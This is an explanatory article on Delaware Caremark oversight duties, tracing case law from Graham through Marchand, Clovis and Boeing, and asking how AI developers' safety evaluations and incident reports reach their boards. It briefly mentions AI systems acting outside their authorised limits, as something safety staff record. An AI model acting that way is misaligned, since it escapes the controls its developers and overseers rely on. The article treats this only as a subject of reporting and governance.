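# Caremark oversight duties and board-level safety reporting at AI developers

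## How a board learns about risk, and who can sue when it does not

A Caremark claim is an allegation that a company's directors or officers breached their duty of loyalty by failing, in bad faith, to oversee the company. The name comes from a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears disputes over how companies are run. Directors' duties are governed by the law of the state where the company is incorporated, wherever it has its offices. Roughly two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in Delaware, according to Meson, a corporate counsel who writes on AI and board duties.

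Stockholders have brought Caremark claims over contaminated ice cream, cancer drugs and aircraft. Board oversight is now also a question at companies that build advanced AI systems. Their staff test models for dangerous capabilities and record when a model acted outside its limits, but it is unclear how much of this their directors see.

### Directors, officers and the papers in between

Under section 141 of the Delaware *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages a company's business or directs the people who do. Stockholders elect the directors, who act together by vote. In a sizeable company, officers such as the chief executive, finance chief and general counsel run the business from day to day under the board's direction. The board usually appoints these officers, and the chief executive often sits on the board. The board can delegate work to a committee of one or more directors,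 which may use nearly all of the board's powers within its remit. Most large companies have an audit committee, and some companies with dangerous products also have a safety committee.

Most directors have other jobs. They meet a handful of times a year, read papers prepared by the officers' staff, and hear presentations the officers have chosen to give. Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees, committees and carefully selected outside experts. H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance*, an entry in an open legal casebook, explains that directors can't be expected to check every detail put before them. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide for general readers, says they should still read management's information critically.

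Section 220(d) of the Delaware Code gives each director a right to examine company records for any purpose reasonably related to the director's job. If the company refuses, it must prove that the purpose is improper. The right is strong on paper, but it helps only directors who already know enough to be suspicious. A director who has heard nothing about a failed safety test has no reason to ask for the results. The legal protection for directors who rely on reports also doesn't help when nobody wrote the report or when it stopped two levels below the board. Oversight claims are mostly about information that never reached the board.

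### Careless directors and disloyal ones

Directors owe the company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care concerns how they reach decisions, including whether they had the material information, how long they spent on it, and whether they took expert advice where they needed it. Delaware courts apply a forgiving standard, gross negligence, which *The Delaware Way* describes as a drastic departure from what one would expect of a careful fiduciary (a person who manages something for another's benefit). They also apply the business judgment rule, a presumption that protects decisions made carefully and in good faith by directors without a conflict of interest, even if those decisions turn out badly. Courts defer in this way because stockholders want directors to take risks, and directors will take fewer if they expect a court to second-guess every failure.

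The duty of loyalty is best known for banning self-dealing, but it also requires good faith. A director may not have the company break the law to increase its profits. *The Delaware Way* also treats compliance oversight as part of this duty, which requires directors to make good-faith efforts to ensure that the company has policies for obeying applicable laws and to monitor whether senior management follows them.

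Whether a director has to pay damages can depend on which duty the director breached. Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code lets a company put a clause in its charter (its founding document, formally the certificate of incorporation) that frees directors from personal liability for damages when they breach the duty of care. Lawyers call this exculpation. The clause can't cover disloyalty, acts or omissions "not in good faith", intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law, or transactions from which the director drew an improper personal benefit. It also covers only damages, so a court can still issue an order against a careless board. In *Cooking Caremark?*, Vick notes that such clauses have become "ubiquitous" for directors.

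Suppose a company's directors skim a long safety summary, miss the warning on page forty and approve a product that injures people. Even if a court thought this grossly negligent, an exculpation clause in the company's charter would spare them from paying damages. Now suppose the directors of another company know that nobody reports to them on safety and choose to leave it that way, or they read the warning, understand it and knowingly ignore it. That is conscious disregard of a known duty, which Delaware courts call bad faith and treat as a breach of loyalty, and no charter can excuse it. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) makes the same distinction between negligent oversight and a sustained or conscious failure that amounts to bad faith.

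Stockholders' lawyers plead bad faith because a claim of mere carelessness would not lead to damages. They must then show something about the directors' state of mind. This requirement is why courts regularly rank Caremark claims among the hardest in corporate law to win, according to *Boeing*, a law-firm analysis by Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas of a 2021 ruling on the aircraft maker's board. A plaintiff can try to show either that the directors utterly failed to set up a reporting system or that they had one and consciously ignored it.

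Officers have less protection than directors. Since August 2022, a charter may also excuse officers from damages for carelessness, but not in suits brought by the company or on its behalf, and oversight suits are usually brought on the company's behalf. An executive who carelessly leaves a serious warning out of the board papers could therefore, in principle, owe damages even if the directors who read those papers would not.

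### A derivative suit, from the harm to the payment

The process starts when the company itself is harmed, for example by a fine, a recall, a wave of custom
lawsuits or a collapse in sales. If the directors' misconduct caused the loss, the company has a claim against them. But the board normally controls the company's litigation, as Bafus, Bretan and colleagues explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Endorses a New Three-Part Demand Futility Test*, and directors seldom vote to sue themselves. A derivative suit lets a stockholder sue on the company's behalf. Business Law Today's *The Demand Review Committee* describes it as two suits in one: a suit to make the company sue, and the company's own suit against the people who harmed it. The stockholder must have owned stock at the time of the wrongdoing, which stops people from buying shares afterwards in order to sue, but there is no minimum holding,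 according to H2O's *DGCL § 327*. Investors, founders and employees who hold shares in a private company can also bring a derivative suit.

A well-advised stockholder asks for documents before suing. Section 220 lets stockholders inspect certain books and records, a right that the legislature narrowed in March 2025. The stockholder makes a written demand under oath, in good faith and for a purpose reasonably related to being a stockholder, and describes the records with reasonable particularity. The usual purpose here is to investigate suspected wrongdoing. The most important records are the minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials that directors received in connection with the actions they took. If the company refuses, or does not reply within five business days, the stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection.

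The records that stockholders obtain before suing can decide a case. Weinstein and colleagues report that Boeing's stockholders obtained more than 44,100 documents, totalling over 630,000 pages, before they filed their complaint. The judge thought it fair to infer that if evidence in the directors' favour did not appear in that production, it did not exist. Where the minutes of a meeting recorded no discussion of aircraft safety, she assumed that there had been none, so an undocumented conversation about safety does little to help a director for this purpose.

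Next comes the complaint, and with it the obstacle that ends many derivative suits. The stockholder must either have asked the board to bring the claim (a "demand") or explain why asking would have been futile. In oversight cases plaintiffs nearly always argue futility, since making a demand concedes that the board is fit to consider it. The current test comes from *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg*, a 2021 decision of the Delaware Supreme Court in which a Facebook stockholder tried to recover what the company had spent on a proposed reclassification of its stock. The court put three questions about each director, of which Corporate Compliance Insights quotes the wording:

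- Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
- Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on the claims?
- Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes for at least half of the board, demand is futile and the stockholder may go ahead with the suit. Wachtell Lipton (2021) describe the count as covering the current directors, so futility is harder to show if the board has replaced most of its members since the harm occurred. General accusations are not enough, because the plaintiff must "allege with particularity" the reasons for not making a demand, under a rule that the Delaware Court of Chancery (2024) applied in a more recent dispute.

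Exculpation also affects whether a stockholder can bypass the board and sue. If the charter frees directors from damages for carelessness, a claim of carelessness does not expose them to a substantial likelihood of liability and so does not make demand futile (Holland & Knight, 2021). Unless the directors gained personally or answer to someone who did, the stockholder has to plead specific facts that suggest bad faith by at least half of the board. This applies to claims against officers too, because the board decides whether the company sues them. In the Boeing case, the judge let the claims against the directors proceed but dismissed those against the officers because the plaintiffs had not explained why the board couldn't fairly consider suing its own executives.

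The defendants then file a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case based on the written filings, before the directors or any other witnesses have testified. The judge assumes that the complaint's specific factual allegations are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and asks whether it is "reasonably conceivable" that the directors breached their duty. If the judge denies the motion, the case continues, but the judge has not found that anyone did anything wrong. This is easy to miss because the best-known oversight opinions come from this stage and contain long, vivid accounts of what directors allegedly failed to do, most of which have never been tested at trial.

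If a case survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiff can obtain emails and testimony, and the defendants have a strong reason to settle. Few of these cases reach a verdict. The court must approve any settlement. The money goes to the company, minus a fee for the stockholder's lawyers, and often comes largely from the directors' insurers. The stockholder who sued benefits only through any increase in the value of the shares. People injured by the product get nothing from a derivative suit and have to bring their own. Settlements can also commit the company to changes in how its board works, which may matter more for safety than the payment.

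Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit and whose directors must balance that benefit, the stockholders' financial interests, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. The Delaware Code gives those people no right to sue over the balance, and stockholders can sue over it only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less).

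### Safety information at an AI developer

Evaluation results are the most common kind of safety information at an AI developer. A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities or behaves unsafely. Staff might ask the model laboratory questions whose answers would help someone make a pathogen, see whether it can break into a simulated computer network, or give it a task with clear limits and watch whether it keeps to them. The result is usually a score, which means little unless the reader knows how the test was run. Testers may have spent two days or two months trying to draw out the capability, with the model's safeguards on or off. A low score may mean that the model lacks the capability or that the test was too weak to reveal it, and a director can't tell which from a one-line summary.

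Large developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a given level, such as tightening security or delaying release. Someone has to judge whether a particular model has reached that level, and this threshold decision determines what follows from the model's test scores. The evidence is often unclear, and staff may be able to conclude only that they can't rule out that the model has reached the level. A useful record of the decision therefore covers who made it and on what evidence, who disagreed, and whether anyone granted an exception to the policy.

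Incident reports come from events rather than planned tests. A safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its authorised limits, whether in training, testing or use. The first sign may be an automated alert or an engineer's message to a colleague, and the severity grade assigned in the first few hours tends to determine who else hears about it.

Outside testers, such as government institutes and independent research groups, examine some models before or after release. They normally send their findings to the staff who arranged the access. Directors may see the full findings, a paragraph about them in the document the company publishes with the model, or neither.

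When a test result worries a researcher, she tells her team lead, who includes it in a written report. A head of safety or an internal review group checks the report against the framework and makes a recommendation, which the executive in charge of the release (often the chief executive) accepts or rejects. The general counsel or corporate secretary helps decide what goes into the board papers, which a board committee may read before the full board does. Developers name and arrange these levels differently, and smaller ones merge several of them, but a finding can easily pass through four or five people before a director can read it. Each of them is likely to shorten it, and some are also responsible for the launch date.

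Commentators on how much safety information the law requires to reach the board have mostly written about companies that use AI. Meson, writing about such companies, argues that the standard is procedural: directors needn't understand how a language model produces its output, but they must make a good-faith effort to supervise the company's reliance on it. The argument seems to apply even more strongly to developers, since the model is their product. The Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* lists companies for which AI is "the very essence" of the business among the settings in which an oversight claim might succeed. Even there, a reporting system need not turn out to be effective, as Weinstein and colleagues note, provided that it reflects a good-faith effort by the board to stay informed about the company's most important risks. Delaware law doesn't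 list the evaluations or incident reports that directors must see, so it is initially up to the board to decide which documents it receives and who delivers them.

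## From no duty to look to a duty to have a reporting system, 1963 to 2020

In 1963, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no reason to suspect lawbreaking didn't have to set up a system to detect it. Directors must now try in good faith to have a reporting system whether or not they suspect anything, and for the risks most central to the business, that system has to reach the board itself. The change came through lawsuits involving electrical equipment, doctors' fees, a bank, ice cream and a cancer drug. Courts ruled on the last three at the motion-to-dismiss stage, so the facts in those rulings are untested allegations.

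### Price-fixing at Allis-Chalmers

Allis-Chalmers, an electrical equipment maker with more than 31,000 employees, 24 plants and 145 sales offices, left most pricing to department managers. Its fourteen directors, four of them company officers, met almost every month, usually for several hours. They reviewed financial and operating data and, once a year, the departments' profit targets, but they didn't set the prices of particular products. From 1956 some employees conspired with rival manufacturers to fix prices and rig bids to electric utilities and government agencies. The company and four employees below board level pleaded guilty to eight federal indictments, and two stockholders sued the directors to recover the company's losses from the crimes.

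The stockholders first alleged that the directors knew of the scheme. When a hearing and depositions produced no evidence of that, they argued instead that the directors should have had a "system of watchfulness", as Justice Wolcott (1963) called it in *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers Mfg. Co.*, which would have exposed the scheme in time to stop it. As evidence of a warning, they pointed to two Federal Trade Commission decrees from 1937 that barred Allis-Chalmers and nine others from agreeing on uniform prices for condensers and turbine generators. Only three of the current directors had ever heard of the decrees. Each had satisfied himself that the company had never done what the decrees prohibited and had consented to them only to avoid the expense of contesting them. The court held that the decrees "were notice of nothing".

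The court also held that directors without cause for suspicion had no duty to "install and operate a corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing. In a company of that size, they couldn't know every employee and had to confine themselves to broad policy, and a Delaware statute protected them when they relied on summaries and reports. Wolcott knew of no rule requiring directors to assume that all employees were would-be criminals.

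The court also gave the directors credit for how they behaved once they had grounds for suspicion. In the summer of 1959, newspapers reported that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, wanted an investigation of identical bids. The director in charge of the group that made the equipment looked into it and found nothing. A grand jury subpoenaed employees that November, the company's lawyers investigated further, and by February 1960 the board had ordered a new antitrust policy. Under *Graham*, a director who ignored obvious danger signs, "either willfully or through inattention", could still be liable. That looks stricter than the law that replaced it, which requires bad faith, because inattention alone doesn't amount to bad faith.

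The rule is weak because suspicion depends on information, and *Graham* didn't require anyone to make sure the board got any. A board that heard only about budgets would rarely have cause to suspect a crime. The finding that the directors knew nothing was also based on a limited record. The four employees refused to answer some questions for fear of incriminating themselves. The stockholders got the papers that had gone to the board, but the courts denied them most of the company's internal papers on the scheme.

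### What Chancellor Allen asked of a reporting system

Caremark International supplied infusions, growth hormone and other treatments to patients outside hospitals. Medicare and Medicaid, the federal health programmes for older and poorer Americans, paid for much of this, and federal law forbade paying doctors to refer patients covered by these programmes. Caremark paid doctors for advice, research and patient monitoring, and some of these doctors prescribed its products. Such contracts were legal, but a consulting fee could easily disguise a payment for referrals. In August 1994 a federal grand jury indicted the company, two of its officers and a Minneapolis doctor who had allegedly received more than $1.1 million for distributing its growth hormone. The first stockholder complaint against the directors is dated the next day. Caremark later pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250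 million in fines and reimbursements, including $98.5 million to private insurers.

The stockholders' lawyers and the directors agreed to settle in June 1995. The lawyers had first asked directors who were also executives to give up stock options, but dropped this request in the negotiations, so the directors would pay nothing. Caremark would promise not to pay for referrals, to tell patients in writing about its financial ties to their doctors, and to set up a compliance committee of four directors that met at least four times a year. Because the settlement would bar all other stockholders from suing over the same events, a judge had to decide whether it was fair to them. To do that, he had to estimate how strong the claims were, which required him to say what the directors' duty was.

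The judge was William Allen, the head of the Court of Chancery. Both sides wanted him to approve the settlement, so nobody argued against it. Allen (1996) warned in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* that his account of the facts therefore didn't deserve the same deference as findings made after a trial.

Allen separated two ways in which a board can lose the company's money. It can make a bad decision, which the business judgment rule protects if the process was rational or in good faith, or it can fail to act because it never considered the matter. Most of what a company does never comes before its directors, yet lower-level employees can still do it enormous damage. *Graham* seemed to excuse directors in that situation unless something had made them suspicious. Allen read the decision more narrowly, to mean only that directors and senior officers aren't at fault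 for assuming that employees are honest when they have no grounds to suspect deception. On his reading, a board still needed a reporting system.

He also thought that the Delaware Supreme Court would reject the broader reading by 1996, even if it had once been right, and gave three reasons:

- The Supreme Court's decisions, particularly those about takeovers, had treated the board's role with growing seriousness.
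- A board can't supervise a company, as section 141 of the corporation statute requires, without relevant and timely information.
- Federal sentencing guidelines adopted in 1991 sharply raised the penalties for corporate crimes and reduced them for companies with programmes to detect and report violations. A director acting in good faith would have to take that into account.

Allen then wrote that the system should be reasonably designed to give senior management and the board enough timely and accurate information for each to reach informed judgments about whether the company is obeying the law and how the business is performing. The information should arrive "as a matter of ordinary operations", so a system that produces a report only after a disaster would fall short. The directors must judge in good faith that the system's concept and design are adequate. The level of detail is a matter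 of business judgment, and Allen accepted that no system will catch every violation or prevent managers from sometimes misleading the board.

Under his standard, a director who didn't know of the wrongdoing would be liable only after "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as an utter failure to try to ensure that a reasonable reporting system existed. He argued that a harsher rule would make capable people less willing to serve on boards.

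Caremark's directors easily met the standard on the record Allen had. Lawyers had reviewed the company's guide to contracts with doctors about once a year, and starting in September 1992, regional officers had to approve each contract with a doctor. In February 1993, the outside auditor told a board committee that it had found no material weaknesses in the company's controls. The company also issued an ethics manual and opened a confidential hotline. Experts had told the board that the contracts were lawful but open to challenge. Allen called the claims "extremely weak" and approved the settlement, which he thought offered only "very modest benefits". The stockholders' lawyers had asked for about $1 million and got $869,000, including expenses.

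The duty is named after a company whose directors had met it, as far as the judge could tell. In describing the duty, the trial judge was predicting what a higher court would hold, and nobody in the case was arguing against him. He wrote that a breach could lead to liability "in theory at least". The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed his prediction ten years later.

### AmSouth and the two prongs

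*Stone v. Ritter*, which confirmed *Caremark*, concerned AmSouth, a bank with about 600 branches in six southeastern states and more than 11,600 employees. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Stone v. Ritter*, two men had run a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The government investigations that followed centred on the bank's failure to file suspicious-activity reports, which the federal Bank Secrecy Act requires when a transaction looks like a sign of crime. AmSouth paid $40 million in fines and $10 million in civil penalties. Stockholders then sued fifteen current and former directors, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *The AmSouth Litigation* (2020). The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, and the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in November 2006.

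The Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard and divided it into two prongs. Under the first, directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls. Under the second, they are liable if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it, cutting themselves off from news of problems that needed their attention. For both prongs, the court required the plaintiff to show that the directors "knew that they were not discharging their fiduciary obligations", as quoted in Compliance Week.

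The court also moved oversight from the duty of care to the duty of loyalty. Allen had discussed it as a matter of care, though he required a lack of good faith for liability. The *Stone* court held that acting in good faith is part of loyalty and that a director can be disloyal without a financial conflict of interest, as Morris James' *Supreme Court Interprets the Duty to Act in Good Faith* explains. According to Gibson Dunn (2006), a failure to act in good faith therefore leads to liability indirectly, by breaching the duty of loyalty.

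The move meant that exculpation clauses no longer protected directors from oversight claims. Caremark's directors had planned to rely on such clauses if their case hadn't settled. The move also made oversight claims harder to prove. In Compliance Week's interpretation, the AmSouth stockholders, like those in *Caremark*, were complaining of negligent oversight, which is no longer enough for liability.

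AmSouth's directors won because the bank had a system. It already had policies for spotting money laundering, and the violations came from a failure to follow them, according to Quimbee's *Stone v. Ritter*. The directors also hadn't received red flags, meaning information that signals a violation of law or serious impending harm and calls for action. Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable for Oversight Failures* (2006) quotes the court's rule that, without red flags, good faith is measured by what the directors did to ensure that a reasonable reporting system existed. Employees can commit crimes and cost the company a fortune without the board breaching its duty. AmSouth's system was evidently not very good, since the Federal Reserve and Alabama's banking regulator had ordered the bank to improve its anti-money-laundering practices,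 but it existed, and the regulators hadn't penalised the directors.

*Stone* did not settle how much a board had to do to keep a court from treating it as having done nothing, or whether managers' own controls would count if nobody had arranged for the results to reach the directors.

### Listeria at Blue Bell

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made only ice cream, in plants in Texas, Oklahoma and Alabama. In early 2015, listeria bacteria in its products made five adults in Kansas and three in Texas ill, and three of the Kansas patients died. Blue Bell recalled everything it had on sale, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workers. It then ran short of cash and had to sell an investor the right to buy 42% of the company. A stockholder used Section 220 to get board papers and sued the directors and two executives.

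In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) separated the allegations about what reached the managers from those about what reached the board. In 2009 federal food inspectors at the Texas plant saw condensation dripping into ice cream cartons and onto wafers, and told the chief executive, Paul Kruse. They returned in 2010 and found ten violations, including another drip. State inspectors in Alabama found problems every year from 2010 to 2014, including standing water and uncapped tanks, and in 2012 inspectors at the Oklahoma plant found a failure to guard against contamination. The company's tests were positive for listeria five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. In April 2014 three tests for coliforms, bacteria that can indicate poor sanitation, were far above the legal limit.

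The board minutes contained almost none of this. A laboratory had reported positive results on 20 and 24 January 2014, but the minutes of the board meetings on 29 January and in February and March don't mention the results or listeria. In April the directors briefly discussed plant operations and heard about a good report from the state's environmental regulator. In September the head of operations told them that an outside sanitation audit "went well", which was the only reference to food safety before the recall. The board met again on 19 February 2015, six days after Texas health officials had notified the company of positive samples, and still didn't discuss listeria. Even after a limited recall on 23 February, the directors left the response to management, and on 25 March they passed a resolution expressing support for the chief executive and his staff.

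The Court of Chancery had dismissed the case in 2018. Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights noted that Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, written procedures for consumer complaints and an outside auditor, and that executives reported regularly to the board on operations. He also noted that nobody had accused the company of lacking the monitoring systems that food law required. He concluded that the stockholder was complaining about how well the controls worked. His reasoning was defensible under *Stone*, where AmSouth's directors had won even though their controls failed.

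The Supreme Court reversed him because the controls he listed belonged to management. It looked for something that the board itself had set up, and on the facts alleged it found three things missing:

- a board committee responsible for food safety;
- a regular process for the full board to devote part of its meetings to food safety, for example every quarter or twice a year;
- a rule or even an expectation that management would deliver important food safety reports to the board.

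Federal rules required Blue Bell's plants to have a written safety plan and hazard controls, which company officials had to monitor, but none of this brought safety reports to the directors. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the court's response to the compliance defence, which was that nominal compliance with the rules doesn't imply that the board had its own system for monitoring food safety. Compliance showed that managers were following standard requirements, as Spivey, Phillips and Pryor (2019) note in *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout*, but it didn't show what the directors had done.

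The regular operations reports didn't help the directors either, because management decided whether to include food safety in them. The court said that *Caremark* would be a "chimera" if such reports were enough, and it called food safety compliance "essential and mission critical" (both quoted by JD Supra). Lawyers took up the phrase "mission critical" for a compliance or safety risk so central to the business that courts expect the board itself to oversee it. Blue Bell was a clear example because it sold a single product that people ate, in an industry with detailed safety rules. The court's "bottom-line requirement", quoted by Jones Day, was that the board must "try". It didn't ask the board to run the plants or choose the right tests.

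The Supreme Court also revived the stockholder's separate claim against Kruse and the head of operations, which had failed in the lower court. He needed to cast doubt on the impartiality of directors holding eight of the board's fifteen votes, and the judge had counted seven. The Supreme Court reached eight by adding W.J. Rankin, a retired finance chief. The Kruse family had given Rankin his start at the company in 1981, and had led a campaign that raised over $450,000 and put his name on a college building. He had once voted against Kruse on whether to split the jobs of chairman and chief executive, but the court thought it much harder to sue a friend than to vote against him. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether Blue Bell's directors had acted in bad faith.

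### Clovis and the slides the directors saw

Less than four months after the Supreme Court reversed him, Slights ruled on a board with the opposite problem. Clovis Oncology had no drugs on sale and relied on investors for funding. Its most promising drug was rociletinib, or Roci, a lung cancer treatment competing with AstraZeneca's Tagrisso for a market worth an estimated $3 billion a year. Both companies needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the most important figure was the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrank meaningfully. Clovis had adopted a standard trial protocol called RECIST, which, according to the stockholders, counts a response only after a second scan confirms it.

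The stockholders obtained about 3,000 pages of company records and alleged that the directors could see the company wasn't following that rule. Slights (2019) describes the records in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, so readers can compare the board's papers with the company's public statements.

| Date of board papers | Response rate the board allegedly saw | What the company told the public |
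|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | 58%, which managers expected to improve as patients had their second and third scans | 58%, in investor calls and an August press release |
| About September 2014 | 63% including unconfirmed responses, beside a confirmed 70% for Tagrisso | A rate "similar" to Tagrisso's in September, and 67% in November |
| December 2014 | A forecast of under 60%, possibly under 50%, by mid-March | The earlier figures again, in an annual report that the directors signed in February 2015 |
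| April 2015 | Between 37.1% and 53.3%, depending on the group of patients | 59%, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* the next day |
| October 2015 | 46%, labelled as a mix of unconfirmed and confirmed responses | 60%, in November |

In July 2015 Clovis raised more than $316 million with a prospectus, signed by every director, that gave the drug's response rate as 60%. A week earlier, managers had received final trial data that put it at 42%. After the FDA insisted on counting only confirmed responses, the company announced in November that the true figure might be as low as 28%. The share price immediately fell 70%, wiping out more than $1 billion of market value. Clovis later withdrew its application for the drug, paid the Securities and Exchange Commission a $20 million penalty, and settled an investor suit for $142 million in cash and stock.

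The stockholders pleaded both prongs. The first failed because they acknowledged that a board committee was responsible for compliance with FDA requirements and that the board reviewed detailed information about the trial at every meeting. Slights doubted that they could prove that no reporting system existed.

The second prong succeeded at this stage. Earlier courts had said that a red flag counts only if someone waves it in a director's face or a careful observer would see it. Slights added that, after *Marchand*, a careful observer is one who keeps watching the company's mission-critical regulatory issues, which at Clovis meant the trial and its rules. The directors argued that no one could have expected them to notice such a technical point. But several had long careers in drug development or in investing in it, one had led many first-in-human trials, and slides shown to them included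 the word "unconfirmed". Slights thought it reasonable to infer that they understood the problem and did nothing.

The directors also argued that they had relied in good faith on management. Slights wouldn't accept that defence at this stage, because the board papers should have prompted questions and everyone knew how much pressure Clovis was under to match Tagrisso. They also claimed that the FDA allowed unconfirmed responses in interim results for drugs on its accelerated approval track, and Slights said they might eventually prove this. He acknowledged that Roci may simply not have worked, in which case better oversight might not have saved the company's value, and the stockholders would struggle to show that the board had caused the loss.

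Under *Graham*, a director could fairly conclude that it was safer to know less. Knowing less is much less safe after *Marchand*, at least for a mission-critical risk, because a board that arranges to hear nothing exposes itself to liability under the first prong of *Caremark*. A board that hears bad news can protect itself by responding to it, even if the response fails.

### The tests after 2019

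Put together, the decisions give a court roughly this sequence of questions about a board:

1. Does the claim concern a failure to oversee legal compliance or safety? If it concerns only an ordinary commercial gamble, it will probably fail.
2. Did the directors make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings information about the risk to the board? For a mission-critical risk, reports that management may send or withhold as it likes are not enough. If the directors knowingly made no effort, they are liable under the first prong.
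3. If there was a system, did red flags reach the board? If none did, and the directors hadn't consciously stopped monitoring the system, they are not liable, even if employees broke the law.
4. If red flags did arrive, did the directors respond in good faith? A slow or clumsy response may be negligent, but conscious inaction leads to liability under the second prong.
5. Did the failure cause the company's loss?

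Lawyers have disagreed about how much of this was new in 2019. Jones Day presented *Marchand* as reinforcing existing law in a case with unusual facts, and repeated Allen's remark that an oversight claim is "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Strine's opinion gives this view good support, because it takes its test almost word for word from *Caremark* and *Stone*. The emphasis on regulated companies was also older. In May 2019, eighteen days before *Marchand*, a Court of Chancery opinion in a dispute over Facebook's records cited academic work finding that Delaware judges were more willing to hold boards liable for failures to monitor legal compliance.

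The case for a real change starts with Slights, who wrote in *Clovis* that oversight "must be more rigorously exercised" when outside regulation governs a company's mission-critical operations. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2019) lead their article for corporate lawyers, *In re Clovis*, with this reading. It goes further than "try". Under *Stone*, the test is whether directors made an effort in good faith, whereas "more rigorously" suggests that some boards must make a greater effort than others. But the Supreme Court had just corrected Slights for being too lenient, so he may have been leaning toward strictness.

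Both sides have a point, but the change in how courts applied the test looks substantial. Slights applied the established test to Blue Bell in 2018 and dismissed the claim, but the Supreme Court applied the same test to the same facts and let it proceed. Directors can still use their business judgment to decide how detailed a reporting system should be, as Allen had allowed, but they can no longer let management decide whether a mission-critical risk reaches them. That made it easier for stockholders to get past a motion to dismiss, though two early-stage rulings are little evidence of how often they would win at trial. Both companies also depended on a single product, so it was unclear how far the reasoning would extend to a large manufacturer with many products until stockholders sued Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX.

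## The Boeing 737 MAX case, 2018 to 2021

Unlike Blue Bell and Clovis, Boeing had four business segments and sold to airlines and the defence industry, although commercial aircraft brought in about 62% of its 2017 revenue. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Regulators grounded the model for twenty months. Boeing estimated in 2020 that the affair had cost it $20 billion, excluding litigation costs. In January 2021 it agreed to pay about $2.5 billion over a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States.

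Two public pension funds, one for state and local government employees in New York and one for police officers and firefighters in Colorado, led a derivative suit. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Zurn (2021), a vice chancellor (judge) of the Court of Chancery, let the main claim against the directors go ahead under both prongs of *Caremark*. The facts she relied on came from the complaint and the company records that the two sides had filed and, as with Blue Bell and Clovis, are untested allegations.

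### MCAS and its single sensor

In 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, announced a fuel-efficient airliner. In response, Boeing planned to put larger engines on its existing 737, which would take about six years, while a new design might take ten. The board approved the plan in August 2011. According to three people who were there, no director asked how the larger engines would affect safety. The directors asked about engine options, staff, the schedule and customer contracts, then gave the chief executive authority over the rest of the programme without requiring him to return to the board.

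The larger engines had to sit differently on the wing, so the aircraft's nose tended to rise in flight. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS originally switched on only when both the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and the vertical acceleration were high. In 2016 Boeing changed the software so that a high angle of attack alone could trigger it at low speed.

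MCAS took that angle from a single sensor on the outside of the aircraft. Birds, lightning or freezing weather could make the sensor misread. If it wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so repeatedly. Engineers had proposed a check for false readings in 2013, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. Boeing's analysis found that a failure could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. The analysts assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, so they rated a hazardous event as almost inconceivable.

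After the 2016 change, Boeing didn't send a new safety assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Its chief technical pilot also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of a report on pilot training, and the pilot manuals contained no substantive description of the software.

### Where safety information stopped

From 2011 to August 2019, Boeing's board had five standing committees: audit; finance; compensation; special programmes; and governance, organisation and nominating. None of their charters mentioned airplane safety. John Briggs, a director who retired in 2011, said the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" it.

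Boeing's audit committee was the most likely committee to take up aircraft safety, because it handled risk and compliance for the whole company. Each year it reviewed the main risks reported by every business unit through a company-wide process, then passed them to the board. That process could have covered aircraft safety, but its papers dealt mostly with production and finance. The committee heard whether Boeing had the cash, equipment and suppliers to build the 737 MAX quickly. It never asked for a presentation on the aircraft's safety, either during development or after the first crash. In December 2018, seven weeks after that crash, the chief compliance officer's update to the committee did not list product safety among the year's compliance risks.

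The word "safety" appeared many times in the board's papers, but it usually referred to the safety of Boeing's workers, as in a programme to reduce factory injuries, or was part of a slogan. The passages that used it contained almost no information about whether the aircraft were safe.

Boeing's main internal channel for product safety concerns was its Safety Review Board, a group of middle managers that included the chief pilot and several senior engineers. It had no reporting line to the directors or even to the most senior officers. No committee of the board of directors reviewed employees' complaints about product safety.

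Boeing employees complained to management about safety. In the summer of 2018 a longtime manager at the 737 factory in Renton, Washington, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that "all my internal warning bells are going off" and that he hesitated to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. When the manager said at a meeting that the armed forces had shut down larger operations over much less serious problems, the programme head answered that the military wasn't a profit-making organisation. The manager retired soon afterwards.

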